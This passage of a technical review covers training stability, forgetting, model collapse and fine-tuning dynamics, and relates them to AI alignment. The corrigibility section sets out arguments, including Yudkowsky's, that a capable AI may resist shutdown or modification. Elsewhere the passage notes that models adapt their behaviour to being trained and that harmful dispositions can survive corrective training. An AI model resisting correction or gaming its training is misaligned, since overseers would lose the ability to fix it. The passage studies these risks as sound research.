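The design grew out of a noisier one that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They copied a network partway through training and trained the copies on different random batches. They then measured the barrier in classification error and counted the network as stable if the barrier was below two percentage points. Only a small network for handwritten digits was stable from initialization. For the others, the error on the straight line between the weights of the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing.

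Copies made later ended up linearly connected. For ResNet-20, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this was true of copies made after about 2,000 steps, or 3% of the run. For the larger ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, it was true of copies made after about 20% of the run.

Copies made later also have less time to separate, which could have produced this pattern on its own. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run, with the learning rate schedule reset, and found the same barriers. Even restarting at a high learning rate did not send the two copies into different basins. The experiment compared the copies only with each other, so they may still have left the basin where the original run would have ended.

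In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found the same transition in several image classifiers within the first two or three epochs. They call the early phase chaotic. But their copies also trained on different batches, so the barrier reflected both the sensitivity of training and continuing noise from the batches.

Summers and Dinneen separated the sources of randomness in training in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). Changing a single bit of the starting weights made the predictions of two runs differ about as much as changing every source of randomness did. The variation in performance between runs stayed about the same for training lengths from 50 to 2,000 epochs.

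Altıntaş and colleagues extended this result to loss barriers and varied both the size and the timing of the perturbation. In their main experiments, they trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for about 25,000 steps. At initialization, a perturbation of 0.01% reliably led to a large barrier, and even changing a single weight was enough to cause one. That change was much smaller than the differences caused by nondeterministic hardware.

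Sensitivity to small perturbations dropped sharply within the first 2% of training. After 0.5%, or 125 steps, the same perturbations already produced much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initialization scale made the copies diverge.

The first 125 small steps probably cause the early drop by moving the network to a less sensitive part of weight space. The learning rate can't easily explain the drop. It rises from near zero to its peak over the first 2% of training, so copies perturbed at step 0 and at step 125 both go on to train at the peak rate.

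At initialization, the direction of the perturbation hardly mattered. Later in training, the networks tolerated random perturbations better than perturbations along the gradient of a fresh batch. We would expect this if a trained network's loss has a few steep directions and many flat ones, because a random perturbation would lie mostly along the flat ones.

Renumbering the hidden units did not lower the barriers. Copies with a higher barrier between them also had more dissimilar internal representations, and averaging two copies' outputs raised accuracy more when their representations were more dissimilar. The early perturbations therefore probably led the copies to learn different functions, although all the networks reached 88–90% test accuracy.

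### Settings that make training more stable

Making the warm-up ten times longer, so that it covered the first 20% of training, made the ResNet more stable. Using a shallower, wider network of similar size also improved stability. Combining the two changes helped more than either alone, but barriers still appeared after perturbations at initialization. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam made training less stable, so the other results may not apply to language models, which are usually trained with Adam.

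The evidence on batch size and weight decay is inconsistent. The main text of *The Butterfly Effect* and its conference poster report that larger batches stabilize training and weight decay destabilizes it, but the appendix reports the reverse for both. The networks trained with larger batches also took 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of batch size.

### Why the separation does not look exponential

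Altıntaş and colleagues recorded the distance and the barrier throughout training, and neither grew exponentially. They consider this contrary to the behavior of a linearized dynamical system. It also seems to conflict with the positive Lyapunov exponents that Jiménez-González and colleagues and Danovski and colleagues measured in small networks, but the results may be compatible.

The studies used very different learning rates. Exponential separation appeared in the small networks mostly at rates between 1 and 10, whereas the ResNet trained at a peak rate of 0.1. However, rates are not directly comparable across networks.

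The time window also matters. In the experiments on handwritten digits, exponential growth lasted for about 30 steps. That is 0.12% of a 25,000-step run, so a reader could easily miss it on a curve covering all of training.

The ResNet curves hint at such a burst, because they were nearly the same for perturbations of every size. Under linear dynamics, a perturbation that starts a thousand times smaller than another in the same direction stays a thousand times smaller. The smaller perturbations must have grown much faster at some point, probably near the start, for the curves to coincide. Recording the distance between runs at each of the first few hundred steps would show whether this growth was exponential.

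The barrier is a poor way to detect exponential growth in the distance between two copies. It is zero between any two points in a region where the loss is convex (curving upwards or flat in every direction), so the distance could grow a millionfold without producing a barrier if both copies stayed in such a region.

Nor does slow growth contradict the linear theory. Altıntaş and colleagues derive the bound

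‖δ_T‖ ≤ ‖δ₀‖e^(λT)

where δ is the difference between the copies and λ comes from the most expansive step of the run. This is an upper limit, and actual growth can be far slower if most steps expand less or if the expanding direction keeps changing. Whether the early phase of the ResNet's training is chaotic in the stricter sense remains open.

### What changes after the early phase

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used almost the same design but varied when they made the comparison as well as when they applied the perturbation. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and used a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷.

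For VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only if the perturbation came before about step 2,500 and the comparison came after that step. The disagreement rate followed a similar pattern. Two copies compared at step 2,000 could seem to share a basin even though they were already heading to different ones. The path of the weights also changed direction around step 2,500, and Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this turn marks the end of the chaotic phase. In ResNet-20, the corresponding change came between steps 100 and 500.

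To see what happens afterwards, they tracked the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example affects the output on another. The kernel changed rapidly at first, then kept changing but only within a narrow range of directions. They call this the cone effect.

This later movement still improved the network, even though it had already settled into a loss basin. When Zhou and colleagues froze the kernel partway through training and continued with a linear approximation, final test accuracy was generally higher the later they froze it. Zhou and colleagues, like Fort and colleagues, studied only image classifiers, so neither study shows when, or whether, a language model goes through the same transition during pretraining.

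### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Altıntaş and colleagues found that fine-tuning is usually orders of magnitude more stable than training from scratch, as expected given that it starts long after the sensitive early phase of pretraining. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. With full pretraining, perturbations of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier, even when applied almost at the start of fine-tuning. When they stopped pretraining after 0.24% of its steps, the network was nearly as sensitive as one trained from scratch.

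The fully pretrained copies did not return to the same weights, however:

| Perturbation near the start of fine-tuning | Final distance between copies | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

Making the perturbation a thousand times larger increased the final distance between the weights by less than 3%. Fine-tuning was still highly sensitive in weight space, since even the smallest perturbation grew to almost the same distance as the largest, but the runs stayed in the same loss basin. A shared loss basin is therefore not evidence that the weights return to an attracting fixed point.

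More pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Altıntaş and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early Transformer for text, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The last checkpoint led to the largest barriers on two of the five tasks: judging whether a sentence answers a question, and judging whether one text follows from another. OLMo, an open language model with a billion parameters, also became less stable with more pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematical word problems.

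Vision Transformers showed a similar pattern. A model that was trained further on ImageNet after its initial pretraining had barriers about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without the extra training, so the contrast is not simply between images and language.

Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may make a model too specialized and therefore brittle. They cite as evidence that the last BERT checkpoint scored worse than the earlier ones on these two tasks before fine-tuning. But all three scored between 44% and 54%, which is close to guessing on tasks with two possible answers. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was the most accurate on both tasks, with 91% on the question-answering task against 89% and 84% for the earlier ones, so the instability did not come with worse performance. Each result also averages only two runs, so the reversal should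 be replicated with more runs before anyone bases an explanation on it.

### One loss basin or several

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuned copies share a basin without deliberate perturbation. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that image models trained from the same pretrained weights stay in the same basin, with similar internal features and weights that are close together. By contrast, models trained from random starting weights land in different basins and make different mistakes, as the survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) summarizes.

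Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found otherwise for text. They compared copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. In each of three tasks, the copies fell into separate groups, with barriers between the groups but not within them.

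Copies in different groups solved the task in different ways. In the largest experiment, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Answering yes when the two sentences share the same words is a shortcut that often works, but it fails on a pair such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". Copies in the smaller group relied heavily on this shortcut, while copies in the larger group were sensitive to sentence structure. The barriers appeared on ordinary validation data, although the difference in strategy was clear only on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut.

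Further training generally did not move copies from one group to the other. When the task was recognizing duplicate questions, some copies near the boundary drifted towards the group that generalized better, but copies near the centre of either group moved closer to it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the groups lie in separate basins that trap training runs. An algorithm for matching units between copies found no reason to renumber them, which makes it less likely that the groups only appear separate because their units are numbered differently. The sharpness of a solution poorly predicted its strategy.

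Both findings can be right. Juneja and colleagues suggest that pretraining limits fine-tuning to a few basins, sometimes just one. The perturbation experiments show that stability is a matter of degree, since every fine-tuning setup has a perturbation size above which copies diverge. Ordinary training noise may be below that threshold for many image models and above it for BERT on some tasks.

### Different weights and different behaviour

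Independent runs that end in different basins might differ in quality or only in detail. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the gap between the best and worst runs was 1.4 percentage points.

Most of this spread was due to luck on the particular test images. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, these runs were only 0.02 percentage points better than average.

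Across the networks, errors on different images were almost independent, and each image had its own error rate. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, about 21.97% of the networks would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did.

This makes it possible to estimate how much runs really differ in quality. Independent errors alone would give test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The difference between the two variances corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, which is the variation that would persist on an unlimited supply of similar images.

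| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| ResNet, 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 0.033 points |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Unlike the other fully trained models, BERT-Large had some fine-tuning runs that were much worse than others, and a larger test set would not have removed the gap.

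Variation between networks also increased on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The cause is unknown. Juneja and colleagues saw a similar pattern in BERT, where copies trained on the same data differed most on sentences unlike that data.

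None of these experiments measured refusals or other values, but they suggest that fine-tuned copies may have nearly the same average refusal rate on prompts similar to the fine-tuning data, yet fail on different prompts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing to refuse each harmful prompt, independently in each run. On average, two copies would each refuse 95% of the prompts but disagree on 9.5% of them. A developer who has checked one copy against a list of dangerous prompts could not assume that a retrained copy would pass the same list.

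Prompts unlike the fine-tuning data are a greater concern, because even the averages may differ between copies on these prompts. A model's values matter a great deal here, since no fine-tuning dataset covers every request the model will receive. Testing a single fine-tuned copy therefore provides weak evidence about how a training procedure instils values, especially if all the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

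The loss barrier cannot show whether a copy has kept a value, because it measures the fine-tuning loss, not the refusal rate. A more direct test would measure the refusal rate of both copies and of the networks on the line between them.

These experiments also perturb the network much more gently than a later stage of training does. They displace the weights once and then continue training on the same data, whereas fine-tuning on different data pushes the weights at every step, often in a consistent direction. A network that tolerates a random displacement may therefore change its behaviour substantially when fine-tuning moves its weights the same distance.

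## Repeated training in models that can be solved exactly

When a model goes through many stages of training in a row, it helps to treat each stage as one step of a map from the model's state at the start of the stage to its state at the end. The earlier vocabulary still applies, with a stage or a full cycle of stages in place of a single update.

Nobody can write this map down for a language model, but for a few simple learners it is a short formula.

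### Cycling through tasks

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a linear model with more weights than each task has training examples. The model trains on one task until it fits the data exactly, then on the next, without access to the earlier data. Each task has many exact solutions, which form a line, a plane or a flat surface of higher dimension. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the outputs on the current task, so it ends at the solution nearest to where it started. A stage is therefore a perpendicular projection onto the solutions of its task:

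wₜ − w* = Pₜ(wₜ₋₁ − w*)

Here w* is a setting of the weights that solves every task, and Pₜ is the projection for the task at stage t.

With two weights and one example per task, the solutions of each task form a line. Suppose the two lines cross at 30° and the weights start on the first line, at distance 1 from the crossing. Training on the second task moves them to distance cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and returning to the first task moves them to 0.75. Each further cycle multiplies the distance by 0.75, so about 6% of the original distance remains after ten cycles. Alternating between the tasks makes the crossing an attractor, although training on either task alone only moves the weights to that task's line.

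In general, the distance shrinks by at least a factor of cos²θ per cycle, where θ is the smallest nonzero angle between the two sets of solutions. The angle has a less obvious effect on forgetting, which Evron and colleagues measure as the squared error on tasks the model has already seen. For two lines, their formula gives the following errors on the first task:

| Angle between the lines | Error after the first visit to task 2 | Error after the tenth visit |
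|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.0075 | 0.0066 |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0.0011 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.000001 |
| 85° | 0.0075 | practically 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

Tasks at intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one visit to each task, but after many visits nearly parallel tasks cause the most, because each projection barely moves the weights towards the point where the tasks' solution sets cross. Evron and colleagues note that the one-visit result agrees with experiments in which neural networks forgot least when two tasks were either very similar or very different.

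If tasks never repeat, forgetting can be almost total. For example, the first task may be followed by 90 others, with all the lines passing through the same point and each turned by 1° from the one before. Each projection shortens the distance to the common solution by only 0.015%, so 98.6% of it is left after 90 stages. The weights are then on a line perpendicular to the first, and the squared error on the first task is 0.97. Going straight from the first task to the last would have caused no error, because a projection between perpendicular lines ends where they cross. A long series of small changes can thus cause far more forgetting than one large change. Evron and colleagues prove that such sequences can make the average forgetting arbitrarily close to complete.

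The damage depends on the order of the tasks. If the same 90 tasks are shuffled, less than a millionth of the distance typically remains, because consecutive lines meet at larger angles. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long enough sequences, even if no task repeats. Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle also prevents it eventually. For T tasks repeated m times each, *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting* (Swartworth et al.) bounds the forgetting by a constant times T²/m, regardless of the number of weights.

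All these results assume that some setting of the weights solves every task. When tasks contradict each other, training has no shared solution to converge to. In the one-weight example from the start, where one loss has its minimum at 0 and the other at 1, alternating between the losses moves the weight between 0 and 1 forever. The same happens with two parallel solution lines, and would happen with two fine-tuning datasets that contain opposite answers to the same prompts, if the model fitted each one completely.

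With three contradictory tasks, the weights can settle into a cycle even if any two of the tasks share a solution. Suppose the solution lines form an equilateral triangle. Projecting onto the sides in turn leads to three points, each a third of the way along its side, and each pass through the tasks reduces the distance from these points by a factor of eight. Reversing the order of the tasks moves each point to two thirds of the way along its side, measured from the same corner. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018) recounts a 1967 theorem of Gubin, Polyak and Raik that cyclic projections onto convex sets approach a cycle of this kind if at least one of the sets is bounded.

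*There is no variational characterization of the cycles* (Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti, 2011) proves that for three or more sets, no function exists whose minima are always these cycles. The cycle reached by repeated training on incompatible data therefore can't in general be found by minimizing some combination of the losses. It depends on the order of the tasks, and the model always satisfies the task it was trained on last.

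Directions in weight space that affect no task's loss behave like neutral directions under a single loss, so the weights keep their original values along them through any number of cycles.

The linear model is a fair approximation for extremely wide networks, whose response to a training step hardly changes during training. It also assumes that each task is trained to convergence, which short fine-tuning runs don't do. In the image classifiers that Zhou and colleagues studied, the response kept changing, which can produce behaviour that fixed projections would not.

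### Recovery before a document returns

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found an example in language models. They fine-tuned the billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles in a fixed random order. The model took ten gradient steps on each article in turn and went through the sequence five times. No two articles appeared together in its input.

After each visit to the first article, the loss on it rose as the model trained on others, which is ordinary forgetting. But during the second pass, the loss peaked at around the sixtieth article and then fell. Before the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that pass. The same happened for the other articles. When the researchers shuffled the other 99 articles before each pass, the loss on the first one rose until the model returned to it.

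They call this anticipatory recovery. It occurred with sequences of 10 to 200 articles, grew stronger with more gradient steps per article and with Adam, and weakened when they froze some of the model's layers or varied the text slightly between passes. It also grew with model size, rising sharply between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Over passes two to five, the 1B model's average loss just before training on each article was 1.03 with the fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling.

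In the projection picture, such a recovery would require the tasks to be arranged in a circle in their training order. In an example with 18 tasks, the solution lines cross at one point and each is turned by 10° from the last, so a nineteenth line would be the first again. If training starts on the first line at distance 1 from the crossing, the squared error on the first task rises to 0.76 halfway through the cycle and falls to 0.02 just before the task returns. Randomly chosen news articles have no such arrangement to begin with, so training has to create it.

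Yang and colleagues found signs that it does. When they reduced the last layer's weights to three dimensions, the weights followed a slowly converging helix that made one full turn per pass. Training on an article also lowered the loss on its neighbours in the sequence, almost as much for the one before as for the one after. The model therefore treated neighbouring articles as similar, which is different from predicting what comes next.

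Their toy model, which suggests how this happens, has slow weights that give each task a position and fast weights that jump to the position of the current task. In the simplest version, the slow weights move each task's position slightly towards the previous task's. If the tasks don't otherwise interact, this first evens out abrupt differences between neighbouring tasks, and the last pattern to fade is a loop on which the tasks lie in training order. The toy model reproduces the shape of the loss curve but, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't explain why the effect is stronger in language models than in other networks.

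Similarity between neighbours may not fully explain the effect. *Is your LLM a Sequence Model on the Training History?* extends it to pretraining in which a burst of examples from one class is followed by a burst from another. Models anticipated the next class even when it could be predicted only from the previous two. The paper also finds that this kind of training tends to align the gradients of classes that follow each other.

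A model can recover forgotten material even when training does not cycle back to it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a Transformer learned two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained on new biographies. When the new biographies overlapped with B but not with A, recall of A collapsed and then partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although A never reappeared in training. Recall of A then declined slowly. So a drop in performance soon after fine-tuning starts can overstate how much the model has lost, and a later rise is no evidence that an attractor is pulling the model back to its old state.

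### Learning from the previous model's outputs

In the second solvable case, each model learns from data the previous one produced. Cognitive scientists studied this process as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the last. In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Griffiths and Kalish showed that a chain of rational learners converges to the learners' prior, the beliefs each one holds before hearing anything. They developed the analysis in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007).

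Suppose that there are two possible languages, A and B, and that every learner starts with an 80% belief in A. A speaker of A utters "a" 90% of the time and "b" otherwise, and a speaker of B does the reverse. Each learner hears a single utterance, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, picks a language with the resulting probabilities and speaks to the next learner. After hearing "b", for instance, it picks A with probability

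(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

If the first speaker uses B, the second uses A with probability 37% and the sixth with probability 77%, and the probability approaches 80% for later speakers. It also approaches 80% if the first speaker uses A. The long-run probability therefore depends on the learners' shared bias and not on the original language.

If each learner hears three utterances instead of one, the sixth speaker uses A with a probability of only 41%. More data per generation slows the convergence but doesn't change the final probabilities, which depend on how learners choose a language. If the prior for A were 95% and learners always picked the more probable language, they would pick A whatever they heard, and B would vanish.

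The theorem requires every learner to start from the same prior. This holds when a developer fine-tunes the same base model in each generation, but not when the developer keeps training the latest model, because the starting point then changes. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used the first design with two open language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them.

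Guo and colleagues measured how consistently the text expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose slightly and then fell when the first dataset was already highly regular, so the initial rise probably did not come only from removing noise. Keeping the 70% of passages that another model rated highest for conveying information sustained the score, while keeping a random 70% did not. They describe the link to Bayesian learners as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. A language model's "prior" here would include both the base model and whatever fine-tuning learns most easily, and nobody can specify that in advance.

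### How variety disappears

The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian distribution. In each generation, we draw 100 samples from the current Gaussian and fit a new one to them. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which divides by the number of samples n, is on average 1 − 1/n times the true variance. After 100 generations, the average variance is therefore 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the original.

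Dividing by n − 1 to correct the estimate keeps the average variance constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in almost every individual run still converges to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1 but whose average logarithm is about −0.010. After 100 generations, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance with the corrected estimate and about 13% with the uncorrected one. A few runs with unusually large variance can raise the average far above the typical value, as can also happen in training on random batches.

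Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse. The fitted variance fluctuates from generation to generation, with no systematic push towards narrowing. But when it shrinks, nothing restores its earlier value, and zero is the only value it can't leave.

Larger samples slow the loss of variance. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the variance falls to zero if the sample size grows in proportion to the generation number or more slowly, and survives if it grows faster. If successive generations use 100, 400, 900 samples and so on, the uncorrected estimate keeps 98% of the variance on average, indefinitely. If they use 100, 200, 300 and so on, the average eventually falls to zero, but after a million generations it is still 87%. A proof of collapse in the limit may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens over the number of generations that any developer will run.

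### When real data prevents collapse

Developers need not throw old data away. Suppose that each generation adds 100 samples to everything collected so far, including the original 100, and fits a Gaussian of known width to the whole set. The newest samples make up only 1/t of the data in generation t, so their random error moves the estimated mean by only 1/t as much. The squared errors add up to a multiple of

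1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After 100 generations, the typical error in the mean is 0.13 standard deviations of the original distribution, compared with 0.10 for the first estimate. If each generation had replaced the data instead, the error would be 1 standard deviation.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves a much more general result for maximum-likelihood estimation. The model's probabilities must change smoothly with its parameters, and the number of samples per generation, n, must grow at least as a power of the logarithm of the number of generations. With high probability, the error then stays within a fixed multiple of √((ln d)/n), where d is the number of parameters, no matter how many generations follow and even as the share of real data in the training set falls towards zero. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches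 the same conclusion for repeated Gaussian estimation and gives a sharp criterion.

Barzilai and Shamir show that the smoothness condition matters by constructing a family of distributions in which the first model is nearly perfect and the second can fail badly, even though the real data are still in the training set. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The first fitted model is almost the same but gives a tiny probability, around 1/n, to numbers between 2 and 3. Among n samples generated from it, there is a fair chance that one falls in that range. The family also contains distributions with an extremely tall, narrow spike, and the second model puts the spike on that sample because doing so greatly raises the likelihood. The example is artificial, but it shows that keeping the real data is not sufficient on its own. They argue that most neural networks approximately satisfy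 their assumptions.

Adding fresh real data can do more than limit the damage. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed a model that estimates the probabilities of the next token in a fixed context. Each generation trains on n new samples, of which on average a share α comes from the true distribution and the rest from the previous model. If R₀ is the expected squared error of the first model, the error eventually settles at

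R₀ / (1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²)

With 1,000 samples per generation, this is 1.3 times the first model's error if half of the data are real, 5 times if 10% are, and 48 times if 1% are. With no real data, it is 1,000 times, which corresponds to a model that always produces the same token.

If the number of samples also grows without limit while the real share stays above some minimum, the error falls to zero. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/t in generation t is enough if the sample size grows as t². Bakshi and Chakraborty contrast this with accumulating old data, which they find can't improve on the first model.

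Both remedies supply a restoring force that pure self-training lacks, because some of the data in each generation still come from the original source. Replay does the same for a language model by mixing data from an earlier training stage into a later one. However, it can only protect behaviour that the replayed data exercise. Every sample from a Gaussian helps estimate both its mean and its variance, whereas a set of replayed conversations might contain no prompt that tests a particular refusal.

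### Reward learning on one's own behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the model also produces its own training data, but a reward decides what it learns from them. The simplest case is a policy that chooses between two actions and has one adjustable number, the logit z. It takes the better-rewarded action with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and that action earns Δr more than the other. The average reward rises by p(1 − p)Δr per unit of z, and p itself also rises by p(1 − p) per unit of z. With infinitely small steps, this gives

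dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²Δr

The time needed to go from a small probability p₀ to one half follows by integration:

t = (1/Δr) × [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

This time is about 13/Δr when p₀ is 10% and 108/Δr when p₀ is 1%. For small p₀ the first term dominates, so the change takes about ten times as long if the better action starts out ten times rarer.

One factor of p is there because the policy can learn from the better action only when it tries it. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of that action removes this factor, since the examples arrive however rarely the policy would have produced them. The equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)², and the times are much shorter:

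| Initial probability of the better action | Time to reach 50% by reward, with Δr = 1 | Time to reach 50% by supervised examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,027 | 14.8 |

A disposition can therefore survive a long period of reinforcement learning that rewards its opposite, merely because the policy hardly ever tries the opposite. With Δr = 1, a policy that starts at 0.1% drifts away from its old behaviour the whole time, but too slowly to notice. If something else, such as a few supervised examples, raises the probability to 10%, the remaining time falls from 1,013 to 13. The old behaviour is not an attractor, because an attractor would have pulled the policy back to 0.1%.

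The standard stability test also misses the danger. Near p = 0, the growth rate of p is approximately pΔr, which goes to zero with p, so the Lyapunov exponent at p = 0 is zero, as it is for a neutral direction. The probability would rise only from 1% to 1.1% in a test lasting 10 units of time.

Real training uses a finite number of samples, which strengthens the protection. If the better action has a probability of one in a million, a run with 100,000 samples has a 90% chance of never sampling it, and then its reward has no influence, however large. In other respects, the two-action model overstates the protection. Given the exact average gradient, natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for the flatness of the probability curve, takes only 4.6/Δr to raise the better action's probability from 1% to 50%. The outputs of a language model also share weights, so rewarding one kind of answer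 can change the probability of another that was never sampled.

The argument applies equally to good and bad dispositions. A trained habit of refusing harmful requests could survive a later stage that slightly rewards compliance, and a harmful habit could survive a stage meant to remove it. Researchers have also seen language models adapt their behaviour to being trained, which matters here because the policy's own choices determine what it learns from.

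### Whether corrigibility has a basin of attraction

In the mechanisms described so far, only the training data can pull a model back towards good behaviour. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a mechanism that might do so without them. A corrigible system helps its overseers notice and correct its faults, and doesn't resist retraining or shutdown. Christiano argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, so that a system that starts out corrigible enough will become more so.

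He compares two systems that help to build their own successors. The first has a slightly distorted version of its overseers' preferences and pursues that version for its own sake, so it builds a successor with the same distortion, and the error persists or drifts. The second also understands its overseers imperfectly, but it wants its successor to share their actual preferences rather than its current guess at them. It therefore points out its uncertainties, accepts corrections and passes on a smaller error. Developers would then only need to specify human values closely enough for the corrections to begin, rather than exactly.

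In dynamical terms, the first system's error is neutral and the second's shrinks. A toy model with invented numbers makes the conditions clearer. Let e be the size of the error before a round of retraining, where e = 1 means that the system gives no help with correcting it. Suppose that a round removes a fraction c(1 − e) of the error, because a more distorted system helps less, and that the retraining adds a new error of size s:

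eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − c(1 − eₜ)eₜ + s

With c = 0.5 and s = 0.08, this map has fixed points at 0.2 and 0.8. Errors that start below 0.8 converge to 0.2, and errors that start above 0.8 grow. A basin exists, as Christiano argued, but the error within it doesn't fall to zero. If s rises above 0.125, both fixed points disappear and the error grows from any starting point. The basin depends on whether each round of training corrects faults faster than it introduces them, which Christiano's argument doesn't establish.

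Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic, rejects the premise that a capable system would stay inclined to help. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that corrigibility conflicts with the reasoning that makes a system good at pursuing goals. A system with almost any goal would fail to achieve it if it were shut down or modified, so a system that reasons well about consequences has a reason to resist. Corrigibility would have to be an exception to this reasoning, and he expected it to be hard to train an exception that would hold as the system became more capable. He also reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, had tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that allows its own shutdown without seeking it.

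In the toy model, this objection means that c falls as capability rises. At c = 0.3, the same new error of 0.08 per round removes the basin. Christiano would reply that the objection applies to systems that pursue a fixed goal of their own, whereas he had in mind systems that aim to do what their overseers want, including accepting correction. The disagreement is partly about which kind of system training produces, and neither the essay nor its critics derive the answer from a training map.

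Even if Christiano is right about such systems, the attraction works through people, not gradient descent. The overseers have to recognize the faults that the system reports and choose training data that correct them. If someone fine-tunes a corrigible model on a fixed dataset of harmful answers, the update depends only on the loss and the weights, and the model's tendency to help its overseers cannot affect that update.

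## Theories of how further fine-tuning changes alignment

Several groups have derived equations for how fine-tuning changes a language model's alignment, measured by scores such as refusal rate. Each group derived its equations for a simplified model and tested the predictions on real language models. The groups disagree about why later training so easily weakens the effects of earlier training.

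### A resting point in preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. A widely used method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model being trained with a frozen copy, the reference. Let r be the probability of the preferred answer divided by the probability of the other. The margin Δ is ln r in the model being trained minus ln r in the reference. DPO minimizes −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant, often 0.1.

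Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the margin as a dynamical system with one variable. With infinitely small steps and suitable units of time, it follows

dΔ/dt = β(1 − σ(βΔ))

The right-hand side is always positive, so there is no fixed point and the margin grows without limit. But its growth keeps slowing, and at β = 0.1 each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds only about 23 to the margin.

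Label smoothing changes this. It treats every label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong, which gives

dΔ/dt = β(1 − ε − σ(βΔ))

Now the margin rises below a certain value and falls above it. That value is an attractor:

Δ* = ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β

Direct preference optimization (DPO) with label smoothing ε trains a model to prefer one response over another, but only up to a finite margin. The margin is the preferred response's gain in log-probability over the reference model minus the rejected response's gain. If the margin itself follows gradient flow, it has a stable fixed point at ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β, where β is DPO's scaling parameter. For ε = β = 0.1, this is about 22. Near the fixed point, a displacement decays at rate β²ε(1 − ε), so it halves in about 770 units of time. Labels that are actually wrong with probability ε have the same average effect as label smoothing.

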